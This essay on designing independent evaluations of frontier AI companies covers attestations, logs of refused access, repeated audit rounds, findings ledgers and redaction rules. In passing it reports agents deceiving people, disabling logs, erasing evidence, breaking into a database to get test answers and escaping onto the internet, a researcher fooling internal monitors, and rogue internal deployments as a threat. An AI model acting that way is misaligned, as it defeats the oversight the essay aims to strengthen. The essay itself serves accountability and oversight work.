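When an evaluator can't examine something itself, it can ask the company for a statement about it. METR did this with its "assurance checklist" for GPT-5. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR paired OpenAI's statements with the assumptions they supported. For example, METR had to assume that it had not overlooked a way to get better performance from the model, and OpenAI stated that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR also had to assume that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunity to sabotage safety work. OpenAI stated that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation functions, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

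These answers are useful because they show the evaluator's assumptions, but their wording is open to interpretation. "Some human oversight" might mean that an engineer approves every action or that someone skims a weekly summary. "Known" covers only what the respondents had heard about. METR published summaries, so the full answers may have been more precise.

A signed statement would be stronger if it named the model version and the date, came from an executive with authority over the subject, and obliged the company to correct it if the facts changed. Tarnwick might write, "We know of no job between 1 January and 28 February in which an agent disabled logging, and we searched the following records." The search matters more than the signature, because an executive can honestly sign a denial if nobody has looked. The evaluator should then mark each statement in its report as checked, partly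 checked or taken on trust, and say which conclusions depend on it.

Interviews can reveal what a carefully drafted statement leaves out. Brundage and colleagues include them in the access an auditor should have. METR also lists them for investigations of serious incidents, along with running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and searching the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so evaluators would have to choose among these methods in a routine round. An hour with the engineer who maintains Tarnwick's logging may take the least effort. The evaluator should choose whom to interview and talk to them without a manager in the room. Staff can still be loyal, cautious or unaware of the problem,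 so interviews work best as a guide to which records to request.

A company could also prove that the model it supplied is the model it uses. It can run the model's files through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file changes the string, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. Tarnwick would give the string to the programme's administrator before testing, and the administrator could compare it with the string for the released version to check that the two files are identical.

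It does not show that the evaluator's questions went to that file. To establish that, someone trustworthy has to watch Tarnwick load the file, or special hardware has to report what is running. Charnock and colleagues discuss secure hardware and cryptographic proofs as ways to give deeper access without exposing secrets, but say these tools probably have to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale. Tarnwick would also have to record the standing instructions, filters and settings, because they affect behaviour too. An easier check is to send the same few hundred questions to the tested and released versions and compare the answers. That would expose a swapped model, though probably not a small change, and it does not cover a model that Tarnwick uses only internally.

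### A log of refused requests

METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation lists the access that OpenAI provided. Readers would learn more if they could also see what an evaluator had asked for and not received. Recording refusals is simple if the evaluator makes every request in writing, sets a deadline for the company to answer, and counts no answer by then as a refusal. Tarnwick's log might look like this.

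| Request | Made | Answer | What the evaluator could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version of the model | 2 March | Granted on 20 March | – |
| Raw reasoning | 2 March | Granted on 4 March | – |
| List of all internal agent jobs in February, with their logs | 2 March | Refused: contains customer data | Whether the agent disables logging in real work |
| Interviews with two logging engineers | 5 March | No answer by 19 March | Whether staff had already noticed a failure |

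A reader of this log would not mistake a clean result for evidence about Tarnwick's internal agents. The log would also put some pressure on Tarnwick, which might rather remove the customer data than see the third row published. The evaluator should write the last column, because Tarnwick would be tempted to describe every gap as minor.

There are two sensible objections to the log. First, METR's confidentiality rules warn staff that confirming a lack of access to something can reveal information by exclusion. If the log recorded that Tarnwick refused access to a named model, it would confirm that the model exists. The programme can avoid most of this problem by publishing the log with the final report and describing requests in general terms. Second, an evaluator could make a company look secretive by requesting things the evaluator didn't need. A standard list of requests, fixed before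 the round and identical for every company, would prevent that and make the refusals comparable. Evaluators would still need to make further requests as they learned more, and the log could mark those as additional.

### Security as a limit on access

A company that refuses access on security grounds may be right. METR (2026) sorts company data into four categories, and the two most sensitive cover unreleased models, hidden reasoning, models without safeguards, training methods, release dates and internal incidents. An evaluator needs nearly all of this for a clean result to mean much, but anyone who stole it could learn a developer's secrets or use a dangerous model without its safeguards.

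Besides using code names, METR lets only the researchers on an evaluation generate or see the model's outputs, and keeps a separate secret copy of its software for each evaluation (METR, 2026). Staff can reach most systems only from approved computers. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Outside experts advise it on security, and it runs tests and audits at least once a year. These measures helped METR get a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers whether an organisation's controls were suitably designed on a particular date, not how well they worked over time.

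They did not prevent two incidents in the following months. In March 2026, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A software fault turned off the login requirement without warning, and an attacker stole a key to publicly available models, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR failed to notice partly because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing and produce many error messages. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so it received no bill that might have revealed the theft.

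In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way into a database of unpublished results, which by mistake included data from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. After a tip-off about the attackers, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A shutdown like that during a one-week evaluation could use up much of the time available.

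METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and increased its monitoring. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. A university group probably could not. If evaluators have to pay for their own security, the requirements will shrink a field that is already too small, so the programme's common fund should cover the expense.

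The company can also reduce the risk without reducing what the evaluator learns. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, using temporary accounts that expire, limiting each evaluator's access to what the work requires, and providing on-site rooms for the most sensitive documents. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of the audit team see certain material, under a stricter non-disclosure agreement. A company that cites security should therefore have to say which of these measures would make the access acceptable, and an answer of "none" should go in the log of refused requests.

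Working on the company's systems can reveal what the evaluator is investigating, though. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording which files each visitor opens. This is a sensible protection against theft, but Tarnwick's managers would also learn from the records that the evaluator had spent an afternoon reading about logging, perhaps weeks before they received the draft report. The agreement could give the records only to Tarnwick's security staff and bar them from sharing anything unless they suspected a breach.

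## Running repeated rounds across several companies

Even with a good contract and deep access, an evaluator that visits only Tarnwick, and only once, can't show whether the company is safer than its competitors or safer than it was last year. Those comparisons require similar evaluations at several companies, repeated over time. METR attempted one round with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026.

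### METR's exercise with four companies

In November 2025, METR proposed assessing each developer as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at its release, and combining the results into public assessments of the industry. The four companies in the pilot gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models themselves. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also collected incidents in which agents had overstepped their instructions or hidden what they did, drawing on public documents, private reports by the companies, and cases of cheating in its own tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the published report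 includes 44 incidents.

METR wrote a private report on each company and in May published a joint report of more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy. A central question was whether AI agents inside a company could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months unless alignment, security and monitoring improved.

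Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The evidence on monitoring was less even across the companies. They had told METR about their monitoring systems, but its closest look came from a researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once, so METR thought current models at the four companies would find it very hard to do the same, though this conclusion rested partly on a test at only one of them.

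Neal & Leroy advised METR on negotiating the agreements, but neither the firm's announcement nor METR's progress report describes the terms. They therefore don't confirm whether a company could block part of the joint report or leave without the public being told. The terms can't be inferred from METR's other contracts, because those differ even when the company is the same. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it cut nothing. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a new arrangement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under the new arrangement.

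METR's home page lists Amazon with the other four among the companies that have piloted its risk assessments, but doesn't specify which exercise Amazon joined. Amazon may have taken part in a separate pilot, and nothing suggests that it withdrew from the joint one. A dated public list of invitations would show whether Amazon was invited to the joint exercise.

A second round with all four companies does not seem to have happened. In late November 2026, METR listed two past exercises, one from February to March and one from August to October. The later exercise appears to have covered Anthropic alone, since the only visible report from it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

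Meanwhile, the companies have been arranging their own assessments. OpenAI announced in November that four research labs, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would each assess it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. For example, Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, while METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the complaint about uneven terms is easy to check. These assessments may well produce deeper evidence than the spring exercise did, but readers will still struggle to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, because the evaluators will have asked different questions, in different months, with different access.

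### A round from invitation to publication

A common round fixes the questions and dates for every company. The suggested calendar below uses the six weeks of testing and the fourteen-day notice period from Tarnwick's agreement.

| Week | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The administrator invites every company on the same day | Companies waiting to see who else joins |
| 3 | The administrator publishes the round register | A refusal that nobody notices |
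| 5–10 | Evaluators run the core tests and the new tests at every company | Comparisons between models several months apart |
| 11–13 | Evaluators write their drafts and number each finding | Findings that vanish between drafts |
| 14–15 | Each company comments on its own draft, and the arbiter rules on cuts | Open-ended delay |
| End of 15 | All the reports come out at the same hour | A company holding back until it has seen its rivals' results |

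Two such rounds a year would leave eleven weeks between them for repairs, new tests and some rest.

The register lists every invited company with its answer, including "no reply", and nobody may delete an entry. It also gives the evaluators' names, the core tests, the number of runs, the publication date and the definition of a severe finding. If a company leaves later, the administrator adds the date and the stage it had reached.

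This conflicts with METR's practice of keeping its work on unreleased models secret, but the register doesn't have to name a model. When every company gives evaluators access in the same fixed weeks, the date of Tarnwick's test no longer reveals when it will next launch a model.

The common testing window is the hardest part to staff. Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its systems. At that rate, four companies would need twenty-four people at once. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive has complained that it can't hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Sharing evaluators between companies may not be possible, because the measures under discussion to protect trade secrets included barring those embedded at one company from working at another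 at the same time, according to an October 2026 Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

A programme could place a small team at each company and have one central team run the core tests remotely for all of them. Every company would then be tested with the same software and scoring rules. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations, for others to use, and at least one government unit uses it. The on-site teams would still differ in skill, which matters most for interviews and record searches. If this arrangement still needed too many people, a ten-week window with staggered visits would be better than a six-week window in which one company got whatever staff were left.

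The new tests deal with whatever has gone wrong since the last round. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, a sensible new test would check whether agents in separate jobs can find a way to exchange messages. All the companies take the same new tests, and none sees them before the window opens.

Companies are most tempted to leave once the drafts go out, because each then knows its own result before other companies or the public do. A company should be free to stop cooperating, but its row should stay in the register and the evaluator should keep the right to publish the draft. A single dispute can't delay everyone else's results, because the evaluator masks any passage still in dispute and publishes the rest.

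### How repeated tests link the rounds

If Tarnwick's agent disables its logging in 8 per cent of jobs in one round and 4 per cent in the next, readers can tell whether Tarnwick has improved only if the jobs were the same, or equally likely to provoke the failure. In the core tests, evaluators therefore keep the tasks, tools, instructions and scoring unchanged, so that a difference in the result reflects a difference in the agent.

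Chance can still produce a difference between rounds. With fifty jobs in each round, the fall from 8 to 4 per cent means two failures instead of four. The standard error of the difference is about 4.7 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. Evaluators would need about 550 jobs per round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size by the usual statistical standard. Fifty jobs are enough to find Tarnwick's problem but far too few to show that Tarnwick has halved it, so the core should contain a few tests with many runs.

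No core lasts forever. When evaluators replace one, they should run the old and new versions side by side for a round.

| Share of jobs with logging disabled | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old core | 8% | 4% | Retired |
| New core | – | 10% | 5% |

The rate halved between the first two rounds on the old core, then halved again on the new one, so it fell by about three-quarters over all three rounds, to the equivalent of 2 per cent on the old core. Without the overlap in round 2, a reader would have compared 8 per cent with 5 and seen a much smaller improvement. The calculation assumes that a change in the agent affects both sets of jobs in proportion. Every replacement also adds some error, so after five or six, a comparison with the first round would not mean much.

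### When the core tests leak or become too easy

A company that runs the tests on its own servers could have a copy of them by the end of the first round. The agreement can forbid the company to keep the tests or train on them, but tests also leak by accident. METR's exposed database held unpublished results, and a similar mistake could expose tasks. Models may also look for the answers themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test they were taking, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

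A leaked test makes a company look better without making its agents safer. To catch this, the evaluators can write new versions of some core tasks, keeping the structure and difficulty but changing the details. Suppose Tarnwick's failure rate drops from 8 to 2 per cent on the old tasks but is 7 per cent on the new versions. Given enough runs, the gap suggests that the agent has learned the old tasks, whether or not anyone at Tarnwick intended it. The evaluators should then publish the result on the new versions and retire the old tasks at every company, since they can't know who else has seen them.

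Tests of ability also become less useful as models improve, even when nobody cheats. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time-horizon measurements take skilled people eight hours or less. By November 2025, frontier models could complete many of them, and METR was building longer ones. When all four companies score 98 per cent, evaluators can no longer use the test to rank them or measure further progress. The register should therefore contain a retirement rule, such as replacing a task after every participating model has completed it in at least 90 per cent of runs. If evaluators decided case by case, a company could lobby to keep the tests it did well on.

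Tests of behaviour are harder to retire by rule, because a perfect score might mean that the agent is safe or that it recognises the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the existing benchmarks. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. If she is right, a programme that freezes its core tests too early could spend years measuring the wrong thing. METR put little weight on benchmarks of agents' propensities in the spring exercise.

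A programme would be wrong, then, to fix only its tests. The core can also include fixed questions about the company's real work, which evaluators answer with the best methods available at the time. "In what share of last month's long internal jobs was the log missing or broken?" will mean the same thing in three years, even if every tool for answering it has changed. But better tools find more problems. If Tarnwick starts keeping a separate list of jobs, its recorded rate of missing or broken logs might rise from 3 to 8 per cent while the agent behaves as before. Evaluators should therefore report changes in monitoring alongside changes in the rate, so that they don't penalise companies for monitoring more closely.

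### Named or pooled results

METR's general conclusion from the spring exercise covered the four companies together, but some incidents were linked to a specific company. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then inserted code to erase the evidence. It also describes an Anthropic agent that looked for loopholes after its user told it not to cheat.

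Pooling findings makes it easier for companies to share embarrassing material, since no single company takes the blame. It also protects a company that agreed to a harder test than the others faced. The researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitors was able to do so because Anthropic had granted access. If a ranking marked Anthropic down for this, other companies would learn to refuse such access.

Pooling also protects the worst company at the expense of the rest. Suppose evaluators run fifty jobs at each of four companies, and Tarnwick's agent disables logging in four of its jobs while the other three agents never do. The pooled rate is 2 per cent, but Tarnwick's rate is 8 per cent and the others' is zero, so a customer can't use the pooled figure to choose between them. Tarnwick knows its own rate, so it can work out that the other three average zero. Pooling therefore hides the difference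 mostly from the public.

Naming each company seems clearly better than pooling results for the core tests, where every company has faced the same tasks with the same access, and for any severe finding. Pooling is easier to justify for evidence that a company volunteered beyond what the round required, such as accounts of internal incidents. Each named result should appear beside a log of the requests that the company refused, so readers can see whether the companies gave comparable access.

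### Fixed dates or release dates

Most of METR's evaluations of individual models have followed the companies' release schedules. This timing is useful for risks that come from the public, because the public first gets access to a model at release. For example, a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons should happen before then.

Evaluations of risks inside a company should not be timed to releases. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a version of the same model without its guardrails and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Transformer describes another incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way on to the internet and posted them publicly. Testing either unreleased model just before its release would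 have been too late. METR has argued since January 2025 that pre-release testing does not adequately manage AI risk, and after the spring exercise it called periodic assessment of companies "much more promising" for misalignment.

Fixed dates leave gaps. Rounds in February and August would have missed the July attack by a few weeks. A company could also delay its internal use of a stronger model until the day after the testing window closed. To discourage this, the programme can require each company to state on publication day whether it has begun using a more capable model since the window closed, and the evaluators can print the answer on the front page. If the new model is much more capable, the company would have to submit it for a short extra test within, say, four weeks, limited to the core tests so that the result is still comparable with the last full round. Tests before a public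 release would continue separately, for the risks that depend on outsiders.

### Five invitations and three published results

Suppose the administrator invites Tarnwick and four other fictional developers, Marrick, Oskell, Pellow and Dunmere. Dunmere declines. Pellow takes part but withdraws after reading its draft report, and its contract lacks the clause that would let the evaluator publish anyway. The evaluators publish the other three reports, and only Tarnwick's contains a severe finding, the logging failure.

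The published rate of severe findings is 33 per cent, or one company in three, but it leaves out two of the five companies that were supposed to take part. Nobody outside knows what evaluators found at Pellow or would have found at Dunmere. The rate across all five could be as low as 20 per cent, if neither had a severe problem, or as high as 60 per cent, if both did.

In general, if the administrator invites n companies, the evaluators publish m results and k of those contain a severe finding, the rate lies between

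k / n and (k + n − m) / n

The width of the range is (n − m) / n, the share of companies with no published result. In a group of five, each missing company widens the range by 20 percentage points, and more testing at the other companies cannot narrow it. Ordinary margins of error do not cover this because they are calculated as if the missing companies resembled the others, but a company may be missing because of its result. Pellow left after reading its draft, which gives readers some reason to lean towards the upper end of the range.

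Publishing Pellow's draft would halve the range. The rate would be between two and three in five if the draft contained a severe finding, and between one and two in five if it didn't. All the remaining uncertainty would come from Dunmere's refusal. A contract that stays in force after a company withdraws therefore helps readers even when the draft contains no severe finding.

The range covers only problems the tests would have found. If the tests miss some severe problems, Marrick and Oskell might have one too, and the real figure could be higher than three in five.

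Missing companies can also create a false trend. Suppose that nothing changes at any company before the next round, except that Tarnwick now declines as well. Marrick and Oskell again have no severe findings, so the published rate falls from one in three to zero, which would look like progress. Across all five companies, the rate could be anywhere from zero to three in five. Evaluators should print this range beside the published rate and measure change only among companies that took part in both rounds. Marrick and Oskell had no severe findings in either round, so that comparison shows no improvement.

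### A ledger of findings

A findings ledger accounts for the evaluators' findings as the register accounts for companies. When the evaluators send out the private drafts, they number each finding and give the administrator a sealed list. On publication day, the administrator reports what happened to each finding.

| Company | Findings in the draft | Published in full | Published with redactions | Withheld |
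|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Marrick | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Oskell | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pellow (withdrew) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dunmere (declined) | No draft | – | – | – |
| Total | 24 | 18 | 4 | 2 |

Three-quarters of the 24 findings were published in full, and 22 were published in some form, but these totals count a spelling mistake in a safety policy the same as an agent that hides its actions. If the ledger also gave each finding's grade, readers could see whether the severe finding at Tarnwick was among the seven published in full or the three published with redactions, and whether either of Pellow's two withheld findings was severe. If either was, disclosing its grade would raise the bottom of the range to two in five without revealing anything about how Pellow trains its models.

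METR has published parts of such a ledger in the footnote to its 2025 sabotage review and in its November 2026 report on Anthropic, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Neither covers several companies. A ledger is most useful when it does, because readers can ask for an explanation if one company regularly has a third of its findings redacted and the others have almost none.

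Evaluators sometimes drop a finding because the company has shown that it was wrong. The ledger needs a separate column for these findings, with a reason for each, or a company that corrects an honest mistake will look as though it suppressed something. This example has no such findings. Counts are also easy to manipulate. Tarnwick could press the evaluator to merge three embarrassing findings into one, and an evaluator who wanted to look productive could split one into three. Giving each finding a fixed number helps, because the ledger would then have to show that findings 4, 5 and 6 had become a single paragraph. But the ledger starts with the private draft, so it doesn't include anything the evaluator chose to leave out of that draft.

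### Grading companies without their permission

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't need the companies' consent. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it collects public evidence about leading AI companies, adds the companies' survey answers, and asks independent experts to grade each company. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covered nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

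No company could opt out. The institute chose the companies by a published rule that considered their places on a public leaderboard on 11 April, their continued investment in frontier models, and the need to include North America, Europe and Asia. It sent out the survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, and the institute graded the other four anyway. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so not answering counts slightly against a company. In the terms of the worked example, all nine companies have a published result, so the range has zero width.

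This approach leaves the institute with shallow evidence. It acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. One indicator is whether a company monitors its internal AI systems. Tarnwick would probably score well on it by publishing a good monitoring policy, because the panel would have no way to learn that the agent switches off the logs.

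Missing answers also affect the grades. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, perhaps because safer companies are more willing to answer, or perhaps because the panel gave lower grades where it had less to read. The institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it did not submit the survey, so part of the drop may reflect missing information rather than worse behaviour.

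The index is also the closest the field has to linked rounds. Of its 37 indicators, 35 come from the previous edition, and the two new ones, on safety incidents and military use, are both in the section on current harms. The other five sections therefore use the same indicators as before. Even in those sections, a grade can change when the company has not, because the panel of seven has one new member and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute could measure this effect by asking the panel to regrade a few of last year's evidence sheets with the companies' names removed.

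An access-based programme could use the index to fill gaps in its results. Dunmere declined its invitation, but the administrator could still print the company's latest public grade in the register, with a note that no outsider had checked the evidence.

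## Redacting and publishing the report

The Future of Life Institute can publish nearly everything its panel reads, because little of it is secret. Evaluators who work inside a company learn much more than they are allowed to publish. This gap was unusually wide in METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Anthropic did not change the main conclusions but removed most of the best evidence for them.

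### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If AI systems greatly speed up work on their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data it received. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and training efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic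 refused to share data. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view.

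The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the index alone could support almost any estimate in that range.

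METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people can work much faster without the whole company speeding up as much. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived.

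Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. In a summary at the top of the public version, METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The cuts included the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR warned that some cuts are hard to describe without revealing what they removed.

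Anthropic let some secrets into the public version, which gives code names and training dates for three unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These newer models raise METR's estimate of the acceleration above the 1.7 times that Anthropic reported in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

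### A conclusion without its evidence

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. He gave no date for releasing the evidence.

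The argument for redaction has some merit. If Anthropic has found techniques that double its pace, publishing them could speed up several other companies. METR might also have seen much less if it had insisted on publishing everything. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all.

Readers must take the conclusion on trust. METR itself raises this objection, writing that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, given how much is at stake. Trust is harder to give because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Two competent evaluators could easily weigh such evidence differently, whereas they should get the same number if they counted the jobs in which Tarnwick's agent disabled its logs.

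A small calculation shows what a reader loses. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company's progress has doubled. The reader also believes that the evaluator would announce a doubling in 80 per cent of cases where it was real and in 20 per cent of cases where it was not. When the evaluator announces one, the reader's estimate should rise to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 per cent

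If the hidden evidence is a hundred times more likely if progress has doubled than if it has not, a reader who could see it would be 98 per cent sure that progress has doubled. If it is only one and a half times more likely, the same reader would be 39 per cent sure. A reader who sees only the conclusion is still 63 per cent sure in both cases, which is much too low in the first and too high in the second. An evaluator can help by stating how strong its evidence is, as METR did with its range and warnings, but readers have to trust that statement as well.

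An evaluator's freedom to publish its own conclusion is still valuable because it can tell the public what a company's report leaves out, as a second METR publication from the same day shows. In August, Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR had read both versions, and it calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's statement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*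 (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had the same right to redact that review, so it deserves some credit for letting the correction appear. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what KSL describes as possibly the biggest such sale ever. News that a company's models are improving twice as fast may please investors even if it alarms regulators. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a conclusion that could only hurt it.

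Redactions can also distort public debate about a report. thezvi observes that the public report centres on the benchmark index, and reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case it isn't allowed to make publicly. METR's wording doesn't go that far, because the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. But a critic who finds a flaw in the index may think they have refuted METR, when METR relied mostly on other evidence. Redacting the analysis of bottlenecks is probably worse. An outside expert might have spotted a bottleneck that METR missed, and METR's changes of mind suggest that such help would have been useful.

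### Why METR published two versions of a review

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that a small, coarse staff survey could not support the report's argument, and noticed one miscounted answer. METR said that if it had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anyone could check that complaint by reading Anthropic's report, and METR's findings in November suggest that it was justified. Outsiders cannot now review METR's November findings in the same way. If METR miscounted something in the evidence it used, only METR and Anthropic could find the mistake, and Anthropic might not hurry to correct one that made it look good.

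Anthropic responded to the May criticism by planning changes to its public report, so METR published two reviews. The original review covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it, and the updated review covers the changes METR expected. Publishing the original kept a record of the weak reasoning and why it needed correcting. Without the updated review, readers of the corrected report would have seen METR object to sentences that were no longer there. METR had not seen Anthropic's final wording, so it promised a further review if the public version contained anything that materially changed its opinion.

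METR had done the same with an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to its page on that review, METR reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March, published both reviews, and explained the differences in an appendix. The appendix matters because few readers will compare two long documents line by line. Likewise, when a passage withheld from a redacted report comes out later, the evaluator should leave the first public version online and publish the fuller one beside it, so that readers can see what the company had held back.

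A company that writes its own report can withhold evidence without redacting anything, by summarising it instead. METR's May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. Yet Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and the full survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. An evaluator who reviews such a report should list the missing evidence as if the company had redacted it.

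### A redaction procedure

The agreement with Tarnwick already restricts cuts to a closed list of reasons. The procedure below lets readers see how Tarnwick uses that list. The time limits are suggestions.

Tarnwick starts by giving each cut it wants a reason code. "Confidential" is not a code, and a request without a code fails.

| Code | Reason | When the words come out |
|---|---|---|
| H | Hazardous detail | After the repair, or after 90 days at the latest; if no repair is possible, the arbiter reviews the cut every year |
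| T | Trade secret | After six months, unless the arbiter accepts a new reason for a longer delay |
| P | Personal data, or information that a third party supplied in confidence | Only with the consent of the person or third party |

Six months may be long enough to protect a trade secret. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, the company now makes about as much progress in six months as it made in a year before October 2025, so its secrets should go out of date about twice as fast. With a much longer delay, outsiders could check the evidence only after the company had replaced the models concerned.

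The evaluator then records the number of words in each cut and describes its subject neutrally, for example "how the agent switched off logging". For very short cuts it should write "fewer than ten words", because an exact length can help a reader guess a name or a number. Tarnwick can object to a description that reveals the secret, but it does not write the description.

Next, the evaluator states whether someone who accepts the rest of the report would still have good reason to accept its conclusion, and whether the redacted passage supports that conclusion, counts against it, or does some of both. METR's terms in November let it answer the first question. Readers also need an answer to the second, because a company could remove the evidence on one side and make the other side look stronger than it is.

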